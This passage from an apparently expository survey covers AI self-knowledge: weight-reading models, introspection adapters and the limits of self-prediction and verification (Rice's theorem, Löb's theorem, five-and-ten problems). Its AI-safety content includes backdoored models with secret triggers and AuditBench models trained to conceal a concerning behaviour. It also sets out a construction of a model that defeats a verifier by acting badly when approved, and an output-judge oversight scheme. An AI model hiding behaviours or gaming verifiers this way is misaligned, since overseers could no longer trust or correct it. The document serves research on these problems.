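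Another difficulty is that different lists of weights can make networks behave identically. The unit from the first section has weights 0.5 and −2 and replaces negative results with zero. Doubling both weights and halving the weight on the unit's outgoing connection leaves the network's output unchanged. Reordering the units, along with their connections, doesn't change the output either.

*Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (Cha, Kim et al., 2026) tested whether programs that classify networks from their weights can cope with such changes. Each network stored a picture of one of six shapes. A program that used statistics of the weights recognised 96.7% of the shapes, but only 24.2% after the researchers reordered and rescaled the units. Guessing would get about 17%. Converting the weights to a standard scale beforehand solved the problem. A program that ignored the weights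 and queried the network at 81 points in the picture scored 100% both before and after the change. Language models also lost accuracy in a separate test, but their answers vary even when the prompt doesn't, and the results did not establish that the changes had altered the pattern of answers.

### What tools change

An agent that can run code can analyze its weights without fitting them all into its context window. It can load one matrix from the file, calculate what it needs, save a few results and move on to the next. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix at 16 bits takes up 134 megabytes, which an ordinary laptop can handle. Only the results enter the context window, such as a list of unusually large rows or the differences between two versions of the file. Human researchers also work from computed results, because 70 billion weights are too many for a person to read.

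*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tests Astra and seven other language models under these conditions. Each model receives a task and a set of weight files, then writes and runs analysis programs before answering. *Computation, not weight access* notes that in Takehi and colleagues' work, too, Astra read small networks as raw numbers but used code and repeated evaluation to edit larger language models.

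In one of their experiments, Astra had to identify a sycophantic language model, one that tells users what they want to hear. It failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. When a tool also let it inspect attention patterns, which record how strongly a model draws on each earlier token, it chose correctly in all three pairs of models. These are very few trials, but the tool gave Astra results from running the model, which it would otherwise have had to work out from hundreds of millions of weights.

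Agents can also plan such investigations. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), agents propose competing explanations of a feature inside a language model, write prompts to test them, and revise the explanations based on the results. The resulting explanations were better than those written in a single attempt. This method would work as well on the agent's own weights as on another model's, so an agent that used it on itself would be in much the same position as an outside researcher.

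### Models that describe weights and changes to them

Training can improve a model's ability to read weights directly. *Weight Oracles* (2026) feeds weights into a language model as lists of numbers in place of words, instead of writing them out as text. In the first stage of training, the model gets a 10 × 8 matrix and a list of eight numbers, and must identify which of the ten products is largest. In the next stage, it must give every product for a 16 × 8 matrix. These two stages used about 768,000 examples each. According to Ahmed, the model eventually learned to simulate small language-model-like networks with up to 99% accuracy, although ordinary code handled the operations that involve no weights.

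Other researchers train models to describe a weight difference, the change that further training makes to a model's weights. This is easier than describing the whole model because a difference can be small and its cause known. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, produced 4,760 such differences. Each gave a model a hidden topic, such as basketball, that the model brought up only when a prompt began with a secret code. The researchers then used 4,660 of the altered models to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights meant to make an altered model name its topic when asked. For a model with 4 billion weights, answers from the remaining 100 altered versions averaged 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

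The model in these experiments never receives a list of its weights. The changed weights are part of the running network and affect its activations, so the adapter may teach the model to describe activations rather than weights. Goel and colleagues leave this question open. *WaXup* (2026) also builds its introspector into the model it analyses, so the introspector has access to every layer's activations.

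Goel and colleagues' adapters had narrow abilities. One that had learned to name hidden topics scored only 1.25 at summarising the news stories on which other models had trained. Adapters trained to report the secret code failed on all 100 test cases for each of five models. The researchers suggest that a network can recognise a code without storing it in an easily recoverable form, much as a computer can check a password using only a scrambled version of it.

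*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports more general results, from a 70-billion-weight model and a wider range of behaviours. The researchers tested their adapter on the 56 models of AuditBench, a benchmark in which every model has a concerning behaviour and has been trained not to disclose it. An investigating agent that used the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method. But the adapter often reported behaviours that a model didn't have. It was also worse at reporting behaviours that were already in the original model when its training began. For two such behaviours, 8% and 10% of the model's reports were correct, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same behaviours later. This is a serious limitation for self-knowledge, because most of what a model does comes from its original training,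 not from the latest change.

In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao trained a full 14-billion-weight model to describe weight differences that they temporarily added to its own weights. Their questions gave no hint of what had changed, and in some training examples the difference was zero or random noise, so that the model would learn to say when there was nothing to report. Given 100 attempts at each new difference, the model produced at least one correct description for 2% of the differences that taught a fact and 16% of those that taught a behaviour. Goel and colleagues' adapter scored far higher, but its test was easier because it always answered the same question about the same kind of change.

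### Do current systems have complete self-access?

Zhang and colleagues argued in July 2026 that researchers have not shown that current systems have complete self-access, meaning a description of themselves full enough to let them recover and modify everything that determines their behaviour. They call this an assessment of current architectures, not a consequence of Kleene's theorem. They also distinguish a bare language model from an agent, and their argument is much stronger for the bare model.

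A bare model's behaviour depends on its weights, but Zhang and colleagues point out that there is no established evidence that deployed models can read or control them, and that there are far too many to fit in a context window. Both points hold for standard architectures. Schmidhuber's design shows that a network could have such access, but only if its builders included it.

Their other reason is less convincing. They argue that because weights are numbers and not symbols, a model can only describe them approximately, and the errors accumulate as the model repeatedly modifies itself. But a 16-bit weight is a string of 16 binary digits, which a computer can copy exactly. The weight file and the code that runs it form a finite program, so Kleene's theorem guarantees that a self-reading version exists. Ordinary code in that version could copy the weights, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that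 the network itself could output them. Errors do accumulate when a network has to predict its weights. The weights of Chang and Lipson's network collapsed to all zeros when regeneration repeatedly replaced them with the network's own predictions.

Zhang and colleagues require a description of an agent to cover both its scaffold and its model. Their example of incomplete access is the Gödel Agent, which rewrites its scaffold but not the model that the scaffold calls. That limit is specific to the Gödel Agent's design. The agent on a personal computer in the first section could open both its scaffold and its weight file, so whether an agent has the complete text depends on permissions, storage and finding the right files.

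But Zhang and colleagues also require that a system be able to use its description, and the evidence supports their caution. They would accept a summary instead of a literal copy of every weight, if the agent could use it to predict the effects of changes. Current models can produce such summaries only for some networks and some questions. In Ahmed's tests, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 had every weight of a network that classified satellite images, but no tools. It interpreted one output as "frog", although the feature that favoured that output responded most strongly to trees.

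## What can a program not work out about itself from its own code?

A program with a complete, correct copy of its own source code may still be unable to work out what it will do. For any general method of predicting what programs do, a programmer can write a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. In the 1930s Alan Turing used a similar argument to show that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The argument rules out a method that works for all programs. It implies much less about any particular program, and less still about a neural network that has a fixed size and always stops.

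### The contrary program

Suppose `predict` is a program that takes the text of any program, always finishes, and returns 0 or 1 as its forecast of what that program will print. The contrary program then works in three steps:

1. It obtains its own text, x, by the construction from the recursion theorem.
2. It runs `predict` on x and gets a forecast, b.
3. It prints 1 − b.

The program prints 1 if `predict` forecasts 0, and 0 if it forecasts 1, so `predict` is wrong about this program.

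A crude predictor is enough for a working example. This one forecasts 1 for any text with an odd number of characters and 0 for any text with an even number:

```python
s = 's = %r\nx = s %% s\nprint(1 - len(x) %% 2)'
x = s % s
print(1 - len(x) % 2)
```

In the last line, `len(x) % 2` is the remainder after dividing the text's length by 2. The program is 80 characters long, so the forecast is 0 and the program prints 1. A more sophisticated predictor would need more code, but the program would still subtract the predictor's forecast from 1.

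The argument depends on that subtraction. Without `1 - `, the program is 72 characters long and prints the forecast itself, so any predictor it used would be right. Most programs never run a predictor on themselves, and the argument doesn't rule out a good predictor being right about all of those.

The predictor also has to finish. If `predict` worked by running the program it received and reporting the output, the contrary program would run forever without printing anything, like the self-simulating program with no step limit in the second section. This predictor would never be wrong about the contrary program, but only because it would never produce a forecast.

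Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, prove a limit on prediction for laboratory experiments with a deadline. They assume that the predictor finishes within a declared number of steps, that the experiment can run the predictor on its own description, and that the forecast can change a setting before the experiment records its result. Under these conditions, some experiment always produces the opposite of the predictor's forecast, even with limited memory and time. Its description is only a fixed amount longer than the predictor's code. They propose building such an experiment with a single photon. While the photon is in flight, a controller would forecast which of two detectors will click and then adjust the apparatus so that the other one does.

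They also argue that a predictor can't avoid being wrong by tossing coins, because the experiment reverses whichever forecast comes up during the run. That is true of the forecast made inside the run, but someone who ran the same predictor separately would get fresh coin tosses and, with a fair coin, would be right half the time. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) uses randomness in a similar way. It describes an idealised device that programs can consult about the probability that a program returns 1. Suppose a program uses the device to find out whether it will probably return 1, and then returns the opposite. The device answers at random with even odds, so the program's probability of returning 1 is exactly one half and neither answer counts as wrong.

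### Halting and Rice's theorem

Turing's result follows from a small change to the contrary program. Suppose `halts` takes any program text and correctly returns "yes" if the program eventually stops and "no" if it runs forever. A program can then obtain its own text, run `halts` on it, and loop forever if the result is "yes" or stop if it is "no". Either answer is wrong, so `halts` can't exist. Logicians call a question undecidable if no program answers it correctly in every case.

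If a program stops, anyone running it will eventually find out, but if it hasn't stopped after a year, it might still stop tomorrow. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies this to decision-makers, which he treats as programs that answer yes, answer no or never answer. Any general method for forecasting their decisions must sometimes be wrong or return "I don't know".

In his doctoral dissertation of 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to almost everything a program might do. A semantic property is one that depends only on the function a program computes. If two programs compute the same function, either both have the property or neither does. Rice's theorem is:

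If some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program text, whether that program has the property.

The recursion theorem gives a short proof. Suppose a program `decide` could tell whether any given program has the property. Let a be a program that has the property and b one that lacks it. Now let e be a program that obtains its own text and runs `decide` on it. If the result is "has it", e does whatever b would do with the same input, so e computes the same function as b and lacks the property. If the result is "lacks it", e does whatever a would do, so e computes the same function as a and has the property. Either way, `decide` is wrong about e.

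Rice's theorem covers questions about the function a program computes, such as whether it returns 0 for every input, whether it ever outputs a certain word, and whether it computes the same function as another program. It doesn't cover whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, which depends on the text, or whether it stops within 1,000 steps on a given input, which depends on how it runs. Anyone can settle the second question by running the program for 1,000 steps.

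*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same construction to AI safety. It assumes a judge, a program that approves or rejects any output given the input that led to it. A model is aligned if the judge approves all its outputs. No verifier can decide this for every model, because someone could build a model that runs the verifier on its own bytes, produces a bad output if the verifier approves it, and behaves well if the verifier rejects it.

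Not every trait people care about is a semantic property, however. Other researchers had used Rice's theorem to argue that no one can decide in general whether a machine is intelligent or safely contained. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) replies that the theorem does not in general settle such questions. For example, whether a machine is contained may depend on the building and network around it as well as on the function it computes.

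### What Rice's theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but we may still be able to verify a particular program. For any one program and one property, the answer is either yes or no, so one of two trivial programs, `print("yes")` and `print("no")`, gives the right answer. The difficulty is finding out which one, and a person can often do that by reading the code. For example, the 83-character program in the second section counts how often a typed character occurs in its own text. It clearly stops after the user types something, because counting takes a single pass through 83 characters.

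The same is true when a program reports on itself. A program that prints "I will stop" and then stops has correctly predicted its own behaviour, and its author could prove this in advance. The contrary program can't correctly predict its own behaviour because what it does depends on the prediction.

Programmers can also make verification easier by limiting what they build. Melo and colleagues suggest starting from a finite set of components and operations with a proven property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This yields an infinite collection of systems that provably have the property, although it excludes most possible programs. Another option is a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". It can be correct whenever it gives a definite answer, and useful if it does so for most programs people actually write.

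Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, defines a verifier as something that can judge an arbitrary program, and correctly cites Rice's theorem to show that none exists. But Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no verifier could certify the behaviour of a sufficiently general AI over all inputs. Rice's theorem doesn't imply this about any given AI system, because it only rules out a method that works for every program, and a proof written for one system need not work for others.

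### The cost of predicting oneself

Halting is undecidable partly because there is no limit on how long a program can run. If a program is limited to T steps, running it for T steps shows what it does. The difficulty in having a program predict its own behavior is then the amount of computation required.

As the second section showed, a run of T steps can't contain a step-by-step simulation of all T. But there are other ways to predict a program. If a program counts to a billion and then prints 7, anyone who reads the code can see what it will print without doing the counting. The program could also include a routine that analyses the program's text and reaches the same conclusion in a few steps.

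Lloyd uses a method that Hartmanis and Stearns published in 1965 to show that no shortcut for forecasting a program's decision works for all programs. Suppose a program f could correctly forecast the yes-or-no decision of any program, on any input, within the same time limit T that the program has to meet. If a program hasn't answered by the deadline, its answer counts as no. Let g be a program that takes a program's text, uses f to forecast what that program decides when given its own text, and returns the opposite. Lloyd treats g as no slower than f, so g also meets the limit, and f should be able to forecast it. But when g receives its own text, it returns the opposite of f's forecast, so the forecast is wrong. To always forecast correctly, f must therefore sometimes take longer than T.

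Lloyd sums this up by saying that simulating yourself is less efficient than being yourself, and concludes that nobody can shorten the process of making a decision. The proof supports a weaker claim, that no general method is fast enough for every decision of every program. Lloyd illustrates the difference with an anecdote. At a favourite restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time but always order the same half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew what he would order.

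### Wolpert's theorem and the predictor-impossibility theorem

The arguments so far concern programs on idealised computers. In two papers from 2000, David Wolpert of NASA looked for limits that would hold for any physical device, however fast or powerful. *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part II* contains the central result for self-prediction: "No physical computer is predictable to itself."

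Wolpert defines a physical computer broadly, as a set of possible inputs and a set of possible outputs, where every output consists of a question and an answer. Such a computer is predictable to itself if, for every yes-or-no question about its own answer, some input guarantees that it answers correctly. One of these questions is "Is your answer 0?", where 1 means yes and 0 means no. An answer of 1 means that the answer is 0, which is false. An answer of 0 means that the answer is not 0, which is also false. Since neither answer is correct, no input can guarantee a correct one, and the computer is not predictable to itself.

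The theorem assumes that every listed input and output occurs in some possible history of the universe, and that someone can ask the computer all these questions. It makes no assumption about speed, memory or programming, so it covers finite and analogue machines, and even machines more powerful than a Turing machine. It shows only that the computer fails on a question about the answer it is giving. A program that predicts it will need 41 megabytes of memory, like the one in the second section, is unaffected, because the prediction doesn't change how much memory the program uses.

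A more recent theorem, from Altman's *Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications* (2026), needs more caution. It concerns a numbered list of programs, each of which accepts or rejects strings of a certain length. If a program accepts at least one string, its target is the set of strings it rejects. Otherwise, its target is empty. The theorem is that no predictor family exists, meaning that no computable procedure can take any program's number and produce a machine that accepts exactly the strings in that program's target.

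The proof alters each of the predictor's machines so that it also accepts the string of all zeros. By the recursion theorem, some program behaves exactly like the altered machine for its own number. This program accepts the string of zeros, so its target is the set of strings it rejects. But apart from that string, it accepts exactly the strings in its target. So it accepts every other string if and only if it rejects that string, which is impossible.

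Altman assumes both that the recursion theorem applies to the list and that every program on the list finishes on each of its finitely many strings. These assumptions conflict, because the recursion theorem applies only if the list includes programs that run forever. If every program finished, a predictor could run the program on every string and reverse the results. Altman's theorem becomes sound if the programs may run forever and only the predictor has to finish, but it is then another version of the contrary program.

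In a revised version, *A Predictor-Impossibility Theorem and Applications* (2026), Altman stops each program after a fixed number of steps. The revised theorem shows only that the strings a program accepts differ from the strings it doesn't accept. Another program with more time could still work out both sets, though Altman goes on to assume that it couldn't. Both versions also include a purported proof of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. The original proof fails because every input lists all its candidate solutions, so a program could quickly check them one after another.

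### Predicting a different program

None of these results stops one agent from predicting another. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) points out that Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict what he will do. For example, for inputs of length n, a program that takes n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps. But if Alice tells Bob her prediction, he might do something else. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) gives a program for an agent that reacts to predictions in this way. Alice can still prove afterwards that she knew, by sealing her prediction in an envelope or by sending it to Bob encrypted and withholding the key until he has acted.

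Anyone can also predict the contrary 80-character program, either by working out its forecast and subtracting that from 1 or by running a copy. The program defeats only the predictor it contains. A programmer could write another program that contains and defeats this improved method, but an outsider with a little more time could predict that program too.

Alice's silence may not be enough, because if Bob can run her method on himself, he can get the prediction without her help. Her method must use something he doesn't have, such as more computing time or secret information. Wani and colleagues turn this into a design rule. The equipment may analyse the description of the current experiment and store the forecast, and people may use the forecast to audit the experiment or set up later ones. But the forecast must not be able to reach any control that could affect the current result. Ordinary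 sensor feedback is still allowed.

Wolpert proves a related limit in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I*. Two computers can't each be able to predict the other if every input to one is possible alongside every input to the other. If the first has to forecast the second's answer, and the second has to forecast the opposite of the first's answer, they can't both be right. But Wolpert also gives an example in which one computer can predict another that can't predict it.

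An AI agent can sometimes study itself as an outsider would. If it runs a copy of its model on a new prompt, it learns how the model responds. Fan and colleagues' model did this when it requested test runs on practice problems. The agent can't use this method to find out how its current session will end, because an exact copy of the session would also start a copy, and so on. It could prevent the copy from using tools, but it would then be predicting a slightly different system.

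### What is left for finite models

Every question about the replies of a standard language model run with ordinary software is decidable. Each pass through the network takes a fixed number of operations, the software stops the model after a set number of tokens, and the number of possible prompts is finite. A checker could therefore, in principle, run the model on every prompt and examine the replies. If the software chooses tokens at random, the checker can calculate the probability of each reply instead.

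This doesn't conflict with the argument about the contrary program, because the checker takes far longer to run than the model, so the model can't run the checker on itself before it has to stop. As Melo and colleagues put it, checking one finite computer takes a much larger one, and checking that one takes a larger one still.

Nobody could run the checker in practice either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5000 possible 1,000-token prompts. A computer that had tested a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^36. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 steps as an example of a practical limit for verification. Even at one step per prompt, that is enough to test every four-token prompt but not every five-token prompt.

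*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats an agent as a program made up of its weights and the code that runs them, and notes that it may never stop, because the code can contain loops and tool calls. Melo and colleagues agree that putting a model in a loop removes the guarantee that it will halt, and propose a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps.

Halting is decidable for a machine with a fixed amount of memory and no outside input. A memory of N bits has 2^N possible states, so a machine that runs for more than 2^N steps must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same cycle forever. But with one megabit of memory, far less than any modern laptop has, this test can take 2^1,000,000 steps.

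### Does guaranteed halting make AI verifiable?

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build AI systems that are certain to halt, because one can then decide whether a system is aligned. For a neural network with inputs of L bits, a checker would have to test 2^L inputs, a task they call "decidable, though intractable". They also claim more broadly that if a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable too.

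The broader claim is false unless the inputs are also limited in length. For any program M, we can write another program that receives a number n, runs M for n steps, and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. The new program halts on every input, and it returns 1 for some n exactly when M eventually stops. A method that could decide whether such programs ever return 1 would therefore solve the halting problem. This problem doesn't arise for a language model, because its context window limits the length of its prompts. Nor does it arise for an agent if its scaffold limits both the number of steps and the amount of text it can read at each step.

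Gumbau Mezquita raises a different objection, based on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950: no program can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether the sentence is true in all finite structures. First-order logic is a formal language for statements about objects and the relations between them. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with some relations defined on them, such as a computer's memory cells and their order.

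No program can decide which sentences are true in all finite structures, because such a program could solve the halting problem. For any Turing machine, one can write a sentence that describes a complete record of its run: what each cell contains at each moment, where the machine is reading, how each step follows from the last, and that the machine finally stops. Some finite structure makes this sentence true if and only if the machine halts, because only a run that halts has a finite record. The program could therefore determine whether the machine halts by checking whether the sentence's negation is true in all finite structures, which is the case exactly when the machine never halts.

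Gumbau Mezquita interprets the finite structures as possible hardware configurations. Under this interpretation, no algorithm can certify safety across all possible configurations, even if every AI system is finite and halts.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies only when there is no upper limit on size, so it doesn't affect any single system. A deployed model has one set of weights, one context window and one limit on its output, and it runs on hardware of a known size. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker could decide by exhaustive search whether any one fixed structure is safe. The same is true of all configurations with up to a trillion memory cells, since there are only finitely many.

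Even then, the theorem is only about a method that works for every sentence. A particular safety requirement might have a simple proof that covers hardware of every size. For example, a program that starts a counter at 1,000, subtracts 1 at each step and stops at zero will stop after 1,000 steps on any machine that runs it correctly. Gumbau Mezquita answers that a system able to modify itself might turn into any configuration, so a guarantee for its present form isn't enough. That argument does not apply to a fixed model.

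Gumbau Mezquita's more practical objection is that, even for one finite structure, the time needed to check a requirement can grow enormously as the requirement becomes more complicated. This is also a worst case, and some requirements are easy to check. But finiteness alone helps little, as Gumbau Mezquita's example of chess shows. The game has about 10^44 positions, so a program could in principle work out the best move in every one, but no computer could examine them all. A language model has vastly more possible 1,000-token prompts. The two papers therefore agree that exhaustive search could in principle verify a single system but is infeasible in practice.

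Melo and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to check a model's outputs instead of predicting them. The judge examines each output before anyone receives it, and if the judge rejects the output, ordinary code substitutes a standard reply that the judge is known to approve. As long as the model and the judge both halt, every output delivered meets the judge's standard, for any prompt and any weights. But the value of this guarantee depends on the judge, and they acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining one that captures what people want. A judge that examines one output at a time may also miss harm that an agent does through a series of individually acceptable steps.

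A proof can also cover every prompt without testing any of them. Fan and colleagues' software drew each token from the 20 most likely, so no prompt could have made it choose the 21st most likely. That follows from a rule in ordinary code, whatever the weights are. Proving that a trained network never gives dangerous advice would be much harder, because the proof would have to account for billions of weights and formally define dangerous advice.

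## Can a program that reads its own code trust its own reasoning?

A program that reasons by formal proof cannot prove that everything it proves is true, unless its proof system is inconsistent and proves falsehoods too. An agent deciding whether to approve a successor or a new version of itself therefore can't justify relying on reasoning just like its own. Access to its own code can also lead an agent to make a bad decision based on a valid proof. Agents that reason with probabilities avoid some of these problems, but the known methods are either impossible to compute or far too slow to use.

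### Would the agent replace itself?

An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not choose to replace its own way of deciding after examining it. A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging describes an agent that fails this test. A predictor that is never wrong tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads.

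Under most standard decision theories, an agent that has seen heads should refuse to pay, because paying would only lose it money. Before the toss, though, the agent would calculate that being willing to pay is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average, while refusing is worth nothing. If it could edit its own code at that point, it would replace its decision rule with one that pays.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define trust in similar terms. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity, and the other may be a later version of itself. They treat reflective consistency as a strict test of rationality. But passing it doesn't prove good judgment, because a program that never compares decision rules will never choose to replace its own.

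### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check any proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, which can also reason about programs and proofs because texts can be numbered. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is:

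> If a formal system includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

Martin Löb published a more general theorem in 1955. For any such system S and any sentence P:

> If S proves "if P is provable in S, then P", then S proves P.

By Löb's theorem, S can prove "if S proves P, then P is true" only when S can already prove P. This may be surprising, since the sentence only expresses confidence in S.

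The proof relies on the diagonal lemma, which is the counterpart of Kleene's recursion theorem for sentences. For any property of sentences that S can express, there is a sentence G such that S proves "G is true if and only if G has this property". Write □P for "P is provable in S", and → for "if … then". The proof also uses three facts about provability:

- If S proves P, then S proves □P, because it can check the proof.
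- S proves that if P → Q and P are both provable, then Q is provable.
- S proves □P → □□P.

Now suppose that S proves □P → P.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L that S proves equivalent to □L → P. Informally, L is the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then P".
2. S can reason that if L is provable, then □L → P is provable too, because it follows from L.
3. S can also reason that if L is provable, then □L is provable, by the third fact. Together with step 2, this makes P provable. So S proves □L → □P.
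4. We supposed that S proves □P → P, so S proves □L → P.
5. By step 1, □L → P is equivalent to L, so S proves L.
6. By the first fact, S proves □L.
7. From steps 4 and 6, S proves P.

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is a false sentence such as 0 = 1. If S proved its own consistency, it would prove that 0 = 1 is not provable, and therefore also "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, S would then prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent.

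### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed why this matters for agents that build other agents. Under their rule, as Fallenstein summarises it in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (2013), an agent takes an action only if it has found a proof that the action achieves its goal.

Suppose such an agent must keep a greenhouse warm overnight and is considering whether to hand the job to a successor with a faster search method. Both follow the rule and use the same system S. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will act only when S proves that the action keeps the greenhouse warm. To approve the successor, the agent must still show that if S proves an action keeps the greenhouse warm, then the action does keep it warm.

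By Löb's theorem, S can prove that step for a given action only if it already proves that the action keeps the greenhouse warm. The agent would therefore have to evaluate every possible action in advance, which is the work it was meant to hand over. A general principle that whatever S proves is true would avoid this, but it also covers 0 = 1, so a system that proved it of itself would be inconsistent. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, affects any agent that has to prove its successors safe, including the Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement.

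The agent can get around the obstacle by choosing a successor with a weaker proof system. Let S₁ be S₀ plus the axiom that everything S₀ proves is true, let S₂ add the same axiom about S₁, and so on. An agent that uses S₁₀ can approve a successor that uses S₉, which can approve one that uses S₈. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and people usually build a successor to get something more capable. The chain also ends at S₀, because an agent that uses S₀ can't approve any successor of this kind. An agent's later self counts as a successor too, so an agent that starts with S₁₀ and has to justify its own reasoning once a day would reach S₀ in ten days.

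Limiting the length of proofs helps only partly. For any fixed number n, S can prove that it has no contradiction whose proof takes at most n symbols, because there are only finitely many such proofs to check. But Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) report in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that nobody knows whether S can prove this in about n symbols. If it can't, an agent may need a higher limit on proof length than the successor it approves, and that successor a higher limit than its own successor, which creates another descending chain.

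Not everyone thinks AI developers need to overcome the obstacle. In a comment on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about this line of research, one reader accepts that it matters for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but would prefer research that assumes a fixed top level in the learning algorithm, with very powerful systems allowed below it. Such a system would never have to approve a replacement for its top level, so it wouldn't need this proof, but its designers would have to get that level right themselves.

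### The five-and-ten problem

A program that has its own code can prove things about its own choices, and these proofs can mislead it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with an agent that has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and cares only about the money. The agent has its own source code and that of its world, which simply pays whatever it takes. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of this form:

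> If I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars.

If the program finds a proof that taking the $5 gets it x and taking the $10 gets it y, with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks safe, since the $10 pays more. But let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. A long enough search finds a proof, and 5 is greater than 0, so the agent takes the $5.
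2. The world then pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can reproduce this argument from the two source codes.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical error and everything it has proved is true, so thinking for longer doesn't help. It takes the $5 because it has proved a statement about the $10 that is true only because it takes the $5. Researchers call this a spurious proof.

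The example depends partly on the agent taking the $10 only by default. An agent that looked for short proofs first and accepted the first complete comparison it found would take the $10, because the honest proof is very short. But a small change to the world can reverse this. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* adds a long computation that the world must finish before it pays out the larger amount. The honest proof must then follow that computation, so the spurious proof, which can ignore it, may be much shorter.

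Slepnev also describes an agent that checks a proof supplied by another program and acts on it if it is valid. The other program can be designed to supply a valid proof that the worse action is best. Checking proofs is therefore not enough to protect the agent if someone else chooses which proofs it sees.

Being slightly unsure what it will do doesn't help the agent much either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly, because a damaged agent would do many other foolish things. If it turns left for that reason, it has learned nothing about the road on the right.

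### Repairs to the five-and-ten problem

Fallenstein points out that the agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work avoid the problem because they never compare actions. They only need to prove that the action they choose is good enough. Because they actually take that action, the statement they prove can't be true merely because its condition is false. The problem returns for a slightly more ambitious agent that keeps a default action unless it can prove that another does better. This agent can choose $5 over a default of $10 by "proving" that the default would pay $1.

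Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule called "playing chicken with the universe" for agents that do compare actions. The agent first checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action, and if it can, it immediately takes that action. A sound system can never prove that the agent won't take an action, because the agent would then take it. The agent therefore never rules out the $10 in advance, and no statement about the $10 is provable merely because the agent won't take it. The rule works like the contrary program in the previous section, except that the agent uses it to protect itself.

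In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) found that the order of the search can have the same effect. In this model, the agent considers each action in turn and looks for a proof of each possible payoff in a fixed order. If it checks a payoff of $5 first for the $5 bill and $0 first for the $10 bill, Benson-Tilsen's theorem predicts that it takes the $5. If it checks the highest possible payoff first for both bills, it takes the $10. With this second order, if the agent could prove that it refuses the $10, the first result it found for that bill would be that taking it pays $10, so it would take it.

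For this class of agents, Benson-Tilsen proved that starting from the best possible outcome is the only search order that guarantees the best choice. But the agents in the model have a device that determines whether any given statement is provable, which no real program could have. Benson-Tilsen also calls the general strategy unappealing, because the agent deliberately limits its knowledge of itself. It's unclear whether the repair is reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with Nesov's rule would keep the rule if it could edit its own code.

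A simpler option is to treat the agent's action as an input to the world and calculate what each input would produce, without using the agent's code. This gives the right answer for the two bills. It is less suitable when the world contains copies or predictors of the agent, because changing one input would not change the copies' actions. Benson-Tilsen wanted agents that could recognise their copies by logical deduction, so the model does not use this method.

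An agent can also learn from experience by occasionally taking each action at random, in a way it can't predict. If it faces enough similar choices, it will discover what the $10 bill is worth. Demski and Garrabrant describe a case where this method misleads the agent. The agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A rare random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it or dismisses it as an anomaly. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent whose policy was to steal. The agent therefore learns what happens when it steals unpredictably, which differs from what would happen if it stole by choice.

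### Cooperation through a Löbian proof

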